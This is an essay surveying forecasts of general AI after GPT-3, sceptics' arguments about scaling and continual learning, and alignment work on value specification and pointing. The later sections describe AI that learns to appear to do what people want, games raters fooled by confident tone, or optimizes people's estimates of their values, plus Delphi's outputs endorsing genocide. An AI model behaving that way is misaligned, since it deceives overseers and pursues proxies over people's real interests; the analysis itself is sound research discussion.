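Irpan had moved his dates before people began playing with GPT-3, though it prompted him to write about the change. He said the exact years came from gut feeling, but he gave reasons for the direction:

- *Surprise.* The field had surprised him more often than he expected since 2015, so he widened his range from 25 years to 35.
- *Tools.* He had judged the difficulty of AGI by the tools of the day. Many small improvements multiply, and ten things that each become 1.26 times better give a tenfold gain.
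- *Labels.* He had expected progress to slow because larger models would need more labelled examples, which people must produce by hand. GPT-3 learned from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence.
- *Computing power.* In 2015 he attributed half of future progress to it and half to better algorithms. He now put the split at 65% to 35%.

The argument about labels is the most informative because it concerns a specific obstacle that GPT-3 seemed to remove, but it is less relevant to the step to general AI. Irpan pointed out that GPT-3 has no notion of intent or agency, and guessed that adding one would be much harder than it sounds. He knew that the scaling formulas would contradict each other at less than ten times GPT-3's size, but saw no good argument for being confident that a model 100 times larger would be much like GPT-3.

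### Two attempts to calculate a date

In a draft report from September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI with a model instead of intuition. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford it as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets rose.

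Cotra had no way to measure the computation needed to train transformative AI, so she estimated it by several comparisons, mostly with biology. The smallest starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which is 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds). GPT-3's training took 3.1 × 10²³, nearly a third as many, though its abilities were plainly not a third of the way to an adult's. Cotra thought that training a machine would probably take far more than the brain's total, and gave this comparison a weight of only 5%. The largest used the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Combining the estimates gave her even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of using biology to forecast when AI would arrive.

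In August 2022 Cotra moved her even-odds date to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She now counted a less capable AI as enough, because one that could automate AI research might soon bring about the rest. She also cited the continued success of scaling over the previous two years. Her comparisons still span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on how she weighted them.

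In December 2020 the researcher Lukas Finnveden tried to link loss to ability. He plotted the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores against their loss, extended the trends to near-perfect scores, and used the scaling formulas to convert the loss into computing power. He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and thought that scaling alone would more likely than not get there with 100,000 to a million times as much. Better algorithms would reduce the cost. His forecast is easier to test than Cotra's, but it predicts when models will do well on benchmarks, and a model with near-perfect scores on reading and pronoun tests might still fall well short of general AI.

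### Who did not move

Some people who took AI seriously learned little from GPT-3. One reader in the thread about its stories already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at about 20%. After an initial fright, this reader decided GPT-3 was roughly what people should have expected after GPT-2, and that changing the forecast now would only correct a mistake made a year earlier. Another reader, commenting on the critique of the GPT-3 paper, thought scaling up existing designs would not lead to AGI.

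The people who did change their forecasts were an unusual group, mostly regular LessWrong readers who had been worrying about AI for years. People who had changed their minds were also more likely to say so than people who hadn't. Jones later wrote that he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it.

AI Impacts gives a better idea of the field by asking researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In 2022, after both GPT-2 and GPT-3, the date was 2059. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Most of the researchers invited did not answer, and the dates are much later when the question is about automating every occupation.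 But each survey asked the same question, and the date moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3's release. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, likewise reported that scaling was still a minority view and that most deep learning researchers had no interest in it.

### How the forecasts turned out

Jones was the first to conclude that he had been wrong. About nine months after his post, he called it shrill and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. No company had announced a project with anything near 100 times GPT-3's computing power. He still thought the money existed, but convincing the people who controlled it was much harder than he had expected. He also realised that he had wrongly assumed others reacted to GPT-3 as strongly as he did.

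The larger models came, but they took three and a half years rather than the months Jones had predicted. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, used about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, announced in March 2023, used between 60 and 70 times as much, and that Google's Gemini Ultra passed 100 times in December 2023.

Gwern made a similar mistake in 2022, when he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In 2025 he called this his most important wrong prediction, because the success of ChatGPT panicked those companies into releasing their own models. Both men had read the technical trend well but misjudged how executives would respond to it. Several of Gwern's technical forecasts did better. For example, he expected that prompting models to reason in writing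 would keep producing large gains, and he noted in 2025 that the gains had not ended. But he graded his own predictions, and many were vague enough for him to grade generously.

Finnveden's estimate was too cautious. GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story, on which GPT-3 had scored 79% and people score about 96%. GPT-4 used less than 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3, while Finnveden had thought that near-perfect scores across his benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times as much. But GPT-4 also benefited from better methods, and it was weaker on some of the other tests, so this doesn't show that his curves were wrong.

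The commenter who raised their probability of transformative AI within five years from 20% to 30% was forecasting through mid-2025. By then AI had not had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so the 20% forecast was slightly more accurate, though one event not happening is weak evidence against a 30% forecast. The forecast from the reader who gave even odds of human-level AI within ten years runs until 2030.

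In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, made more predictions that could be checked, in a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He expected that by 2023 companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars training single models and build chatbots that were entertaining but erratic. Both predictions were close to correct. The clear dates he gave for new abilities were often too late. He predicted that AIs would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a program that had finished in the top 10% of players in an online league. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026, but ChatGPT came out in the same month as Meta's program.

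Irpan revised his forecast again in January 2024. He moved his date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2035 to 2028, added a 25% chance by 2035, and kept his date for a 50% chance at 2045.

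## Doubts among safety researchers that larger language models would become general AI

Some people who took the risks of AI seriously accepted the scaling formulas but doubted that bigger language models would become general AI. In November 2021 nostalgebraist published *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft that made his complaint about prompts part of a wider argument. He agreed with the people he called enthusiasts that the loss would keep falling and that somebody would pay for larger models. He also agreed that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, because the text it has to predict includes textbooks on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of mathematics.

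nostalgebraist disagreed with the enthusiasts about how much larger a model must be to become noticeably smarter. The scaling formulas predict something important if it has to grow tenfold, but not if it has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The abilities that people associate with general AI might even appear only when the loss is very close to its minimum, where an improvement would be too small to tell from noise. The enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, so an affordable increase in size had already made a difference. He thought the evidence for this was poor, since it came from prompted benchmarks and people's impressions.

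### What extra size does to a model

A small rise in the probability of the right token lowers the loss most when that probability is low. Going from 1% to 2% lowers it by 0.69, while going from 50% to 51% lowers it by 0.02. nostalgebraist argued that when a model grows, the extra capacity therefore goes first to the kinds of text it handles worst. On this view, a model becomes passable at nearly everything before it becomes good at anything, and further growth mostly makes it produce passable text more often.

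OpenAI had published a chart in which small models answered "George Washington" when asked for either the first or the second US president, and only models with about 3 billion parameters got both right. nostalgebraist instead gave the models a plain list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The small GPT-2 models gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten most likely predictions. This suggested that the ability grew gradually rather than appearing at 3 billion parameters. His test was easier than OpenAI's, though, because the list appears all over the web in the same order, and a model can partly memorize it without understanding what "second president" means.

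His other evidence was long experience. His blog-posting program had written more than 80,000 posts, running on a series of models from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters, and he could hardly notice any single upgrade. He also described a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies, turns up alive in the hospital wing, and gives way to a review praising the film's humour. Larger models went on for longer before a collapse like this, he thought, but collapsed just as badly. He made these predictions:

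- Larger models would automate the routine language work that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them.
- They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, or really in any way that GPT-2 was not.
- They would more often write text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would stay weak at it compared with their other skills, and little would come of it.
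- They might one day become parts of a general AI.

When he wrote the draft, the only exception he knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic, which had improved suddenly. Before publishing, he added that in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, scores on two tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

### Small errors over long tasks

The best reply came from janus, a pseudonymous writer who had used GPT-3 heavily. Many tasks take a chain of steps, and a single bad step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 tokens:

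| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model that improves smoothly on each token can therefore go from useless to reliable on the whole task. janus and some collaborators had seen something similar in mathematics problems, where larger models were much better at working in several steps but improved more gradually when they had to answer immediately.

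nostalgebraist admitted that he hadn't thought of this. He pointed out that ordinary writing is also a long chain of tokens, yet its quality rises smoothly, partly because one odd word seldom ruins a paragraph. The multiplication matters only while reliability is passing through a certain range. But he granted that for any task with many steps the range must come somewhere, and this weakens his forecast a good deal. Larger models might well do nothing new at each step and still finish jobs that no smaller model could finish.

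nostalgebraist and janus also disagreed about how GPT-3 sorted numbers. When janus asked it to sort five whole numbers, it succeeded 28% of the time from a description in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. janus thought that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always use the skill. nostalgebraist doubted that it had a sorting procedure at all. He suspected that it stored many programming tutorials in compressed form and blended the ones that resembled the prompt, which is usually enough to sort a short list of small numbers. He compared this to running a compression program on a mathematical treatise he didn't understand. He expected such "compressed memorization" to hide the lack of real abstraction for a long time. That would make the flaw hard to test for, though trying lists longer than any in the tutorials would have been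 a start.

In *gpt-4 prediction*, written after ChatGPT came out, nostalgebraist forecast that GPT-4 would not be very useful. He was wrong, as programmers and office workers were soon using it every day, but one of his reasons has held up better. He noted that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator, so the order in which models gain abilities has little to do with how hard those abilities seem to people. If so, benchmark trends are a poor basis for predicting which ability will come next or for ruling one out.

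### Interpolation and the parabola

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a January 2022 LessWrong post by a researcher in AI for medical imaging, argues that scaling has limits because neural networks, including transformers, work by interpolating between their training examples. Its main example is the curve y = x². The post claims that a network will never learn that this is the rule, however much data it sees and however many parameters it has.

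A simple network can be accurate within the range of its training data and far off outside it. Many networks are built from units that produce only straight lines with bends. Suppose such a network learns the curve y = x² from the whole numbers between 0 and 10 and joins the points with straight lines. At x = 4.5 it gives 20.5, close to the true value of 20.25. Beyond 10 it has no more bends, so it continues the last line, which rises by 19 for each step. At x = 100 it gives 1,810, while the true value is 10,000. More examples between 0 and 10 would nearly eliminate the first error but barely change the second.

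Science depends on rules that hold beyond the data that suggested them, such as Galileo's finding that the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on its length and not its weight. The post's author doubted that a future GPT could read about pendulums, arrive at such a rule and apply it consistently. GPT-3's test scores seemed to support this doubt. It scored 35% on multiple-choice questions in high-school physics, where guessing gives 25%, and did barely better than guessing on college physics, although its training text probably contained the equations. The author concluded that a scaled-up GPT was less dangerous than many safety researchers feared.

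The post discusses a counterexample called grokking. Power and colleagues, in *Grokking* (2021), had trained small transformers on simple arithmetic and found that some memorised the training examples and then, much later, began to get unseen examples right. The post's author expected this to be rare, because the network must be able to carry out the exact rule and training must happen to find it. The post cites Springer and Kenyon's *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (2021) as evidence. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Springer and Kenyon trained a small network on more than a million random grids. Its design could express the rules exactly, but it failed to learn to predict even two steps ahead. Networks with many more weights than the rules required did better, which fits poorly with the post's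 argument because it suggests that extra size helps training find a rule.

Commenters disputed the premise that networks interpolate between their training examples. One wrote that, taken literally, it is false, because networks never see nearly enough examples to fill in the space between them. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten GPT-3 tokens, and GPT-3 trained on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so almost any prompt of a paragraph or more is new. A defender can say that the network interpolates in some internal space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The commenter replied that it isn't clear that interpolating there meaningfully limits the network, particularly since the network learns the space itself.

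Taking logarithms of the parabola y = x² gives log y = 2 log x, which is a straight line. A network that had learned to represent numbers by their logarithms could continue that line and be right at x = 100, or at a million. Interpolation therefore fails on the parabola only if the network has the wrong representation. A language model, unlike the simple network, can also write down "y = x²" and calculate.

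The author also borrowed an argument from the physicist David Deutsch, who imagined an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could predict whether a spaceship design would explode, but not explain how to fix it. The author recognized the obvious reply, that one could ask the oracle to predict what an engineer would write in the instruction manual, and made the more modest claim that training a network only to predict well encourages it to take shortcuts.

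The post's short-term forecasts were too low. For the following year it expected slightly better video-game characters, summaries, translations and code completion, but ChatGPT came out ten months later. It also expected a different design to overtake transformers soon, but most large language models still use them. Results on FrontierMath, a set of original and largely unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, are harder to square with the view that these systems only fill in gaps. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. This also counts against nostalgebraist's expectation that language models would make little progress in abstract reasoning. But developers did more than make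 the models larger, so it doesn't show that he was wrong about what size alone could achieve.

### Byrnes on the brain's way of searching

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher interested in how people might build the brain's algorithms into machines, doubted that a transformer could form new concepts and keep them. Solving a math problem that somebody else has posed may not require new concepts. Byrnes posted his argument in July 2020, but he had very low confidence in it and nearly deleted it.

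He thought of understanding as a search through generative models, each a guess about what is out there that predicts what one would see if it were right. To read a handwritten digit, a program can have one model for each of the ten digits and find the one most likely to have produced the image. People seem to do something similar. Someone looking at a photograph of a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute and then suddenly see it, because the search has had more time. Models can also be combined if their predictions are compatible. "Purple" and "jar" combine into a purple jar, but "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other.

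Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search, with each layer doing something like one round of it. He strongly believed that GPT-3 had human-like concepts, which is a good deal more than Marcus or Mitchell had granted GPT-2. But he expected an imitation of the search to fall short of the real thing in three ways:

- *New concepts.* After reading many texts that use a term such as "quantum capacitance", GPT-N would learn to use it properly. Byrnes doubted that it could do so after one good explanation in its training text, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. An explanation in the prompt would take it only a step or two beyond the ideas that people commonly use.
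- *Thinking time.* A person can think for longer about a harder problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if they reproduce the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search, it will never get any further.
- *Unfamiliar cases.* The imitation would hold only within the range of the training text and might behave strangely outside it. Byrnes was less sure of this.

Enthusiasts often cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Byrnes agreed with Sutton, but pointed out that this doesn't make every general method good enough for every problem. The simplest kind of neural network is also a general method, but no amount of computing power will make it do what a transformer does.

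Byrnes's example of a computation poorly suited to neural networks was tree search, in which a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves. DeepMind's engineers had written the search into their program AlphaZero by hand, and Byrnes guessed that a network trained to imitate the search might be a million times less efficient. Gwern replied that researchers had already built networks that do their own planning, that AlphaZero's network plays strongly with the search switched off, and that a larger network could probably make up the difference. Byrnes still thought that general AI might need substantial changes to existing designs, but he now found it easier to believe that engineers could make them with the usual components of neural networks.

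### Written reasoning and the limit on thinking time

Another reader suggested letting the model use the page as a scratch pad, where it could also write commands for an ordinary computer to run. This turned out to be the most important reply. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so an answer it gives immediately can depend on at most 96 steps in sequence. If it writes out its working first, each token goes back in at the bottom layer, so after 1,000 tokens the final answer can depend on a chain of up to 96,000 steps. The model can lengthen the chain by writing more.

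GPT-3 reasoned better when prompted with "Let's think step by step", an early sign that writing out the steps helps language models. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. Byrnes's limit on thinking time no longer holds for these models. They can also drop a bad argument partway through their written reasoning and start again, which nostalgebraist had noted GPT-3 could not do. He had compared his own thinking to a game between a fluent babbler and a critic who throws out most of what the babbler produces.

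However, the scratch pad carries little information from one step to the next. One token out of 50,257 holds at most 15.6 bits, and nothing else the upper layers have worked out reaches the bottom layer at the next step. Byrnes's present argument against language models depends on this limit.

### Whether a finished model can go on learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do. Most current AI systems lack it. A user can explain something to a language model at length, but the model will remember none of it in the next conversation unless some added memory supplies it.

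In 2023 Byrnes put a warning on his old post that readers should not assume he still agreed with most of it. But his doubt about new concepts has become the centre of his argument. In comments on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he proposes a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that builds on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, for these reasons:

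1. The concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.
2. To write its first token, the model must make sense of the textbooks in a single pass through its layers, and there are too few layers for that many dependent steps.
3. To write its second token, it starts again from the bottom with the same weights, so the textbooks are as unintelligible as before.
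4. Its notes are just more text on the page, and it cannot understand them either.

A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but after a few weeks she would understand them. That understanding would come mostly from changes in her brain and much less from her notes. If she could send the notes back to herself at the start, she would still need those weeks to learn. Byrnes similarly argues that owning a library of textbooks doesn't make anyone a mathematician.

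One commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought that larger ones might not. The commenter suggested that a model could write an explanation of matrices suited to how it reads, so that its lower layers could process the idea quickly and its upper layers could build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations, and to try another when one didn't work. Byrnes answered that no page could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra. Another commenter found this convincing and expected that compressing weeks of human learning into about ten steps would be extremely inefficient.

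The dispute is about how much a good explanation can compress. Byrnes is surely right that something is lost at each token, but he has not shown that the loss is fatal, and his "no possible page" is a very strong claim about texts that nobody has tried to write. He notes that nobody has run the experiment and offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models do worse on unusual private code than on familiar kinds of work. Both fit his theory, but companies would want better data even if models could learn well from a prompt.

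The commenter who had defended written notes also questioned how much the answer matters. They argued that a model that can't learn the equivalent of linear algebra on the job might still automate AI research, where a lot of work that needs only existing concepts remains. Another commenter pointed to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes did not count this as "real" continual learning. The claim in his title is narrower than it may sound, because if a program repeatedly collected a model's experience and retrained the model on it, he would credit any lasting learning to that program and not to the model's imitation of people. He did not argue in the post that such a system was impossible.

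### The sceptics in 2026

Ordinary benchmarks don't settle the matter, because they test what a model can do and not how much it learns. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who designs tests of continual learning, makes this complaint about the field in general. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, comes closer because it puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, while the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

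This is hard to reconcile with the pessimism in 2020 about how far a model can get without changing its weights. Someone who had read only Byrnes's first post would probably have expected a much lower score. The result is easier to reconcile with his present argument, because a game that a person can work out in one sitting has few layers of concepts that build on one another, while linear algebra takes weeks to learn. He also says that mathematicians do not credit language models with useful new conceptual frames. The new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are only partial evidence against this, since a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

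Other sceptics have also kept their positions. Marcus disputed in September that Astra was general AI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Neither man specified in these statements which result would change his mind. Byrnes did specify one in his thought experiment, though testing it would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text.

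Scott Alexander responds to such doubts that even if general AI needs a new idea, this may not delay it much. AI companies are content to scale up their models while that works, and if it stopped working they could all turn their researchers to finding the idea. If he is right, Byrnes's objection is more about how general AI will be built than when. Alexander's argument also assumes that more researchers would find the idea sooner, which the history of the field only partly supports.

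Some of Alexander's readers thought the obstacle to continual learning was commercial. Companies replace their best models every few months, and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start over each time. Others worried that models would learn too slowly. A person may need five or ten demonstrations of a task, and an assistant that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000. It would meet the definition of continual learning, but few employers would have the patience to train it.

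## From writing down human values to pointing at concepts a model has learned

MIRI's work on getting a capable machine to pursue what people want had started from value specification, the task of writing human values down. After GPT-3, some safety researchers thought this would be unnecessary, because a model trained on enough human writing would already have learned those values.

### A wish that left something out

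The usual illustration of why value specification is hard was *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a tiny time machine. The owner describes an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. The owner can also make some outcomes likelier than others. If the device resets 99% of the futures in which a coin comes up heads and 1% of those in which it comes up tails, the odds of tails rise from even to 99 to 1.

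The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner picks out her body from a photograph and sets the Pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Suppose the Pump is set to make a future ten times as likely for every ten metres between the mother and the centre. Without the Pump, there is a 10% chance that a firefighter carries her out to 30 metres and a one in 10,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. The Pump multiplies the first by 10³ and the second by 10¹⁰, so the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue.

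The owner could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. Each fix adds another judgment to the wish, and there are always more to add. The owner also cares about the mother's health, her peace of mind, and the family dog that might die fetching help. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The Kolmogorov complexity of a person's values, K(V), is the length of the shortest program that reproduces every judgment the person would make. Yudkowsky thought K(V) was finite but large, so any short wish would leave something out.

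MIRI's Nate Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, applied the same worry to AI. A superintelligent machine told to cure cancer will do what it was programmed to do, which may not match what its designers intended. He therefore looked at ways to build a system that learns what to value, for example from labelled data.

An AI also can't fully determine a person's values by watching what they do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats a person's values as a function V that gives a value to each outcome. An AI that watches the person forms an estimate, V′, but many different estimates fit the same behaviour. Someone who always buys fair-trade coffee may care about farmers, like the taste, or want to impress a flatmate. All three motives lead to the same purchases while the flatmate lives there, but someone who only wanted to impress the flatmate may stop buying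 it after the flatmate moves out.

### What a text predictor learns about approval

People also explain themselves in writing, and a language model is trained to predict those explanations. After a sentence about a man who takes the last seat while a pregnant woman stands, "selfish" is more likely than "generous". A model with no notion of what people disapprove of would predict badly here and in many similar cases. Training therefore pushes the model to represent what people mean and approve of, just as it pushes the model to learn facts such as who wrote *On the Origin of Species*.

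The task then becomes value pointing, which means directing a system at a concept of human values it has already learned. K(V) is still as large as before, but K(V | M), the length of the shortest program that reproduces the judgments when it can call a trained model M, may be very small. That program might be little more than a question to the model.

Researchers still have to select the right concept and make it govern what the system does. Selecting it is difficult because a model that predicts human writing well has to predict the writing of torturers as well as saints. It needs some representation of what a torturer approves of, what people claim to approve of in company, and what they approve of in private.

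### Wentworth's "Alignment By Default"

In August 2020, less than three months after the GPT-3 paper, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considered in *Alignment By Default* whether ordinary progress in deep learning might produce an aligned AI without special effort. He thought this plausible but unlikely. His argument has five steps:

1. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do. Their values are in it somewhere, just as they are in the people, but nobody could point to them. Predictive power alone therefore isn't enough.
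2. The same is true of a molecular simulation of a forest and the concept "tree". Yet in many trained neural networks, one neuron, or a simple combination of a few, tracks whether there is a tree.
3. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps whatever information about a thing matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no difference to someone on the next hill. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it learns the summary.
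4. "Human" is probably a natural abstraction too, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values.
5. Developers then train the system on data about what people want. Such data is only ever a stand-in for human values. But a system that already represents those values can score well by using them, and it may never work out how the developers really collected the data. He gave this step a chance of 10 to 20%.

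Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14%. Wentworth estimated the whole path's chance of success at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors.

The fifth step needs data of just the right quality. Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers, and 50 of their marks are mistakes. If the mistakes are random, "what people value" predicts 95% of the marks, and no simple rule does better. If a confident tone fooled the raters all 50 times, then "what the raters will mark highly" predicts all 1,000, and training favours it. Wentworth warned that there might be no level of data quality at which his plan works.

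A model that predicts better doesn't obviously help. As a reader of a later debate pointed out, it makes every target easier to point to, including the wrong ones. Suppose the probability that training picks a target is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits needed to single it out among the model's concepts. If human values take 50 bits and "what the raters will mark highly" takes 40, training is about 1,000 times as likely to pick the second. If a better model cut both figures by 20 bits, the ratio would stay the same.

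Wentworth expected that if the plan failed, it would probably be because the system had learned to appear to do what people want. He later became more confident (85% or higher) that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less confident that human values themselves are. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI, but he expects its concepts about possible actions or its own workings to differ more from people's. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort.

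### The pointers problem

Later in 2020, Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to state what a system should learn. He modelled a person as an agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | a], where X is everything in the person's model of the world and u(X) is how much the person values it. The person observes very little of X directly. For example, they infer a friend's happiness from a smile. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables, and Wentworth claimed that human values depend mostly on them. A rating can depend only on what the rater observes, O, so at best it reflects the rater's estimate, E[u(X) | O].

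In his example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of the worlds a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. The scores below are invented:

| World | Score if the person knew everything | Score from the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No genocide, slightly poorer | 95 | 95 |
| Genocide that reaches the news | 5 | 5 |
| Genocide that stays out of the news, slightly richer | 5 | 100 |

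An AI that learns from the right-hand column will aim for the third world. It has learned that people dislike seeing mass graves. More rankings of the same kind won't correct it, because the pictures from the first and third worlds differ only in wealth. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a shorter restatement, describes such an AI as optimizing people's estimates of their values.

Wentworth considered having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead. But people can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and some actions don't fit their picture of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's. Watching people's choices wouldn't reveal everything they value either, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

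Some latent variables in a person's model of the world also correspond to nothing real. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, while an AI that uses its own model may find nothing in it that matches what the person values.

Language models help with part of this. People write that they care about strangers, and that an unreported genocide is as bad as a reported one, so a model can learn from text that people value things they cannot see. But the rater in the example still sees only the pictures, and the AI learns from those ratings. Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AIs that only imitate people, which have other problems. A language model trained only on text comes close to that exception, but no longer does once developers start training it on ratings.

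### Testing what models know about right and wrong

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues measured how well language models predict ordinary moral judgments. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples, which English-speaking crowd workers wrote and labelled. The researchers left out cases the workers disagreed on. They gave GPT-3 a few examples in its prompt and fine-tuned several much smaller models on the dataset.

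| Area | Guessing | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an everyday action is clearly wrong | 50.0 | 73.3 | 90.4 |
| Which of two situations is more pleasant | 50.0 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| Whether a claim about fairness is reasonable | 6.3 | 15.2 | 59.9 |
| Whether an excuse or a duty is reasonable | 6.3 | 15.9 | 64.1 |
| Which character trait someone shows | 8.2 | 18.2 | 64.1 |

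The scores are percentages. In the last three rows, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly, so guessing scores very low. GPT-3's 15.2% on fairness, where each group has four questions, would correspond to about 62% on single questions if its errors were independent.

GPT-3 had picked up some moral knowledge from text, but it was patchy. It compared better with fine-tuned models on a harder set of questions about everyday actions, chosen because simpler models tended to get them wrong. GPT-3 scored 66.0% on these and the best fine-tuned model 63.4%, so some of the fine-tuned models' lead on the ordinary questions probably came from superficial cues. A better prompt might have raised GPT-3's score here, as on the other tests.

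In October 2021 Jiang, Hwang and colleagues released Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, some from ETHICS. People who checked its answers agreed with up to 92.1% of them. GPT-3 scored 52.3% with no examples in its prompt, and the researchers concluded that scale alone doesn't give a language model human values. GPT-3 did much better with examples, though still not as well as Delphi, so part of the gap came from the prompt.

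The researchers also put Delphi online, where users soon found its weaknesses. When someone asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi's output was that they should. It also rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Small changes in wording could change its output from condemnation to approval.

A score of 92% on typical questions therefore gives little protection against anyone who searches for the exceptions. Delphi's users searched by hand, for fun. A planner that compared millions of plans and kept the one Delphi rated highest would act like the Outcome Pump and tend to choose a plan that Delphi had badly misjudged.

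### The dispute over Barnett's post

GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most such questions. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which separates two problems: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. He argued that MIRI's writers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than they had thought.

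Barnett thought it mattered that GPT-4 would give its judgments when asked, because an AI that understood human values perfectly could still lie or stay silent, and then nobody could use it to judge outcomes. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

He had several pieces of evidence about what MIRI expected:

- Soares had written in *The Value Learning Problem* that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
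- In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this pretty realistic, as fictional depictions of AI go.
- In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.
- Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, granted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

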